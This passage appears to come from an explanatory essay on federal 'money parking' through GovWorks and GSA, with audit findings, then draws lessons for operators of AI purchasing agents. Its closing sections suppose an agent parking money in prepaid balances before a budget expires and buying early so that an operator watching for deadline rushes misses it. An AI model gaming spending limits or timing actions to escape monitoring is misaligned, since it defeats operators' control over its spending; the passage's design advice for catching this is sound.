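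This had been easier because GovWorks didn't operate under the Economy Act, the usual law for purchases between agencies. That act required Defense to take back money that the other agency hadn't used or committed by the time it expired. The law GovWorks operated under had no such requirement, so GovWorks could keep the money if the original order was valid.

Auditors had found similar problems at GSA. Of the 75 Defense purchases they reviewed, 38 had improper funding and 74 lacked adequate agreements, according to the Department of Defense auditors' 2005 report. Nextgov's *DOD IG criticizes GSA buys* (2005) reports that $1 billion to $2 billion in military funds expired or became unavailable over five years, though the causes included poor planning as well as parking. By January 2007, Defense had not resolved the 38 cases, worth $301 million, and auditors had identified another 69 potential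 violations worth $130.6 million, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Potential Antideficiency Act Violations on DoD Purchases Made Through Non-DoD Agencies* (2007).

The Defense Department responded by requiring specific descriptions in its orders and setting out how to recover expired money. It began paying GovWorks only after it completed work or delivered goods. It also told GovWorks to refuse orders above $100,000 that lacked a senior official's written approval, according to Nextgov's *DOD limits GovWorks buys to $100K* (2007).

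A later audit by the Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General found five more potential violations, worth $6.9 million. Staff had accepted some Defense orders on 30 September 2010, the last day of the fiscal year, and the rules for the two kinds of order still didn't match. The September rush also continued. In the last week of fiscal 2016, Defense committed $19.8 billion, compared with a weekly average of $5.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *End-Year DOD Contract Spending*.

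### What an operator can take from this

Parked money closely resembles a prepaid balance. An agent that puts $500 into a registrar account before its card expires can decide later what to buy, as the Army did at GovWorks. Based on the Defense Department's changes, the operator could allow a top-up only for a named purchase, require the agent to make that purchase within a few days, and have the provider return any unspent money.

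The American rules also show why a maximum term for agents would need exceptions, and why each exception needs its own limit. A ban on prepayment with no exceptions would stop a government agency from subscribing to a newspaper that charges by the year. But each exception gives a buyer a way to spend money before it expires. An operator that allows longer terms for domains, for example, should also cap how many the agent may register.

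An official who parks money risks disciplinary action. The Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to commit money that Congress hasn't provided, and knowingly and wilfully violating it is a crime. An agent has no salary or career to lose, so a rule that relies on later punishment would have to deter its operator or developer instead.

Audits are also too slow for agents. GAO ruled on the $3,600 nearly seven years after the Army transferred it, whereas an agent can start spending a new budget within minutes. But software can check an agent's order before payment, while federal auditors usually saw the paperwork afterwards.

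Agents could also time their purchases differently from agencies. Agencies know their money expires on 30 September, so they can wait until the last week to spend it. An agent whose operator might withdraw the budget at any moment has no safe date to wait for and might buy early, so an operator watching only for a rush before a deadline could miss the purchase.
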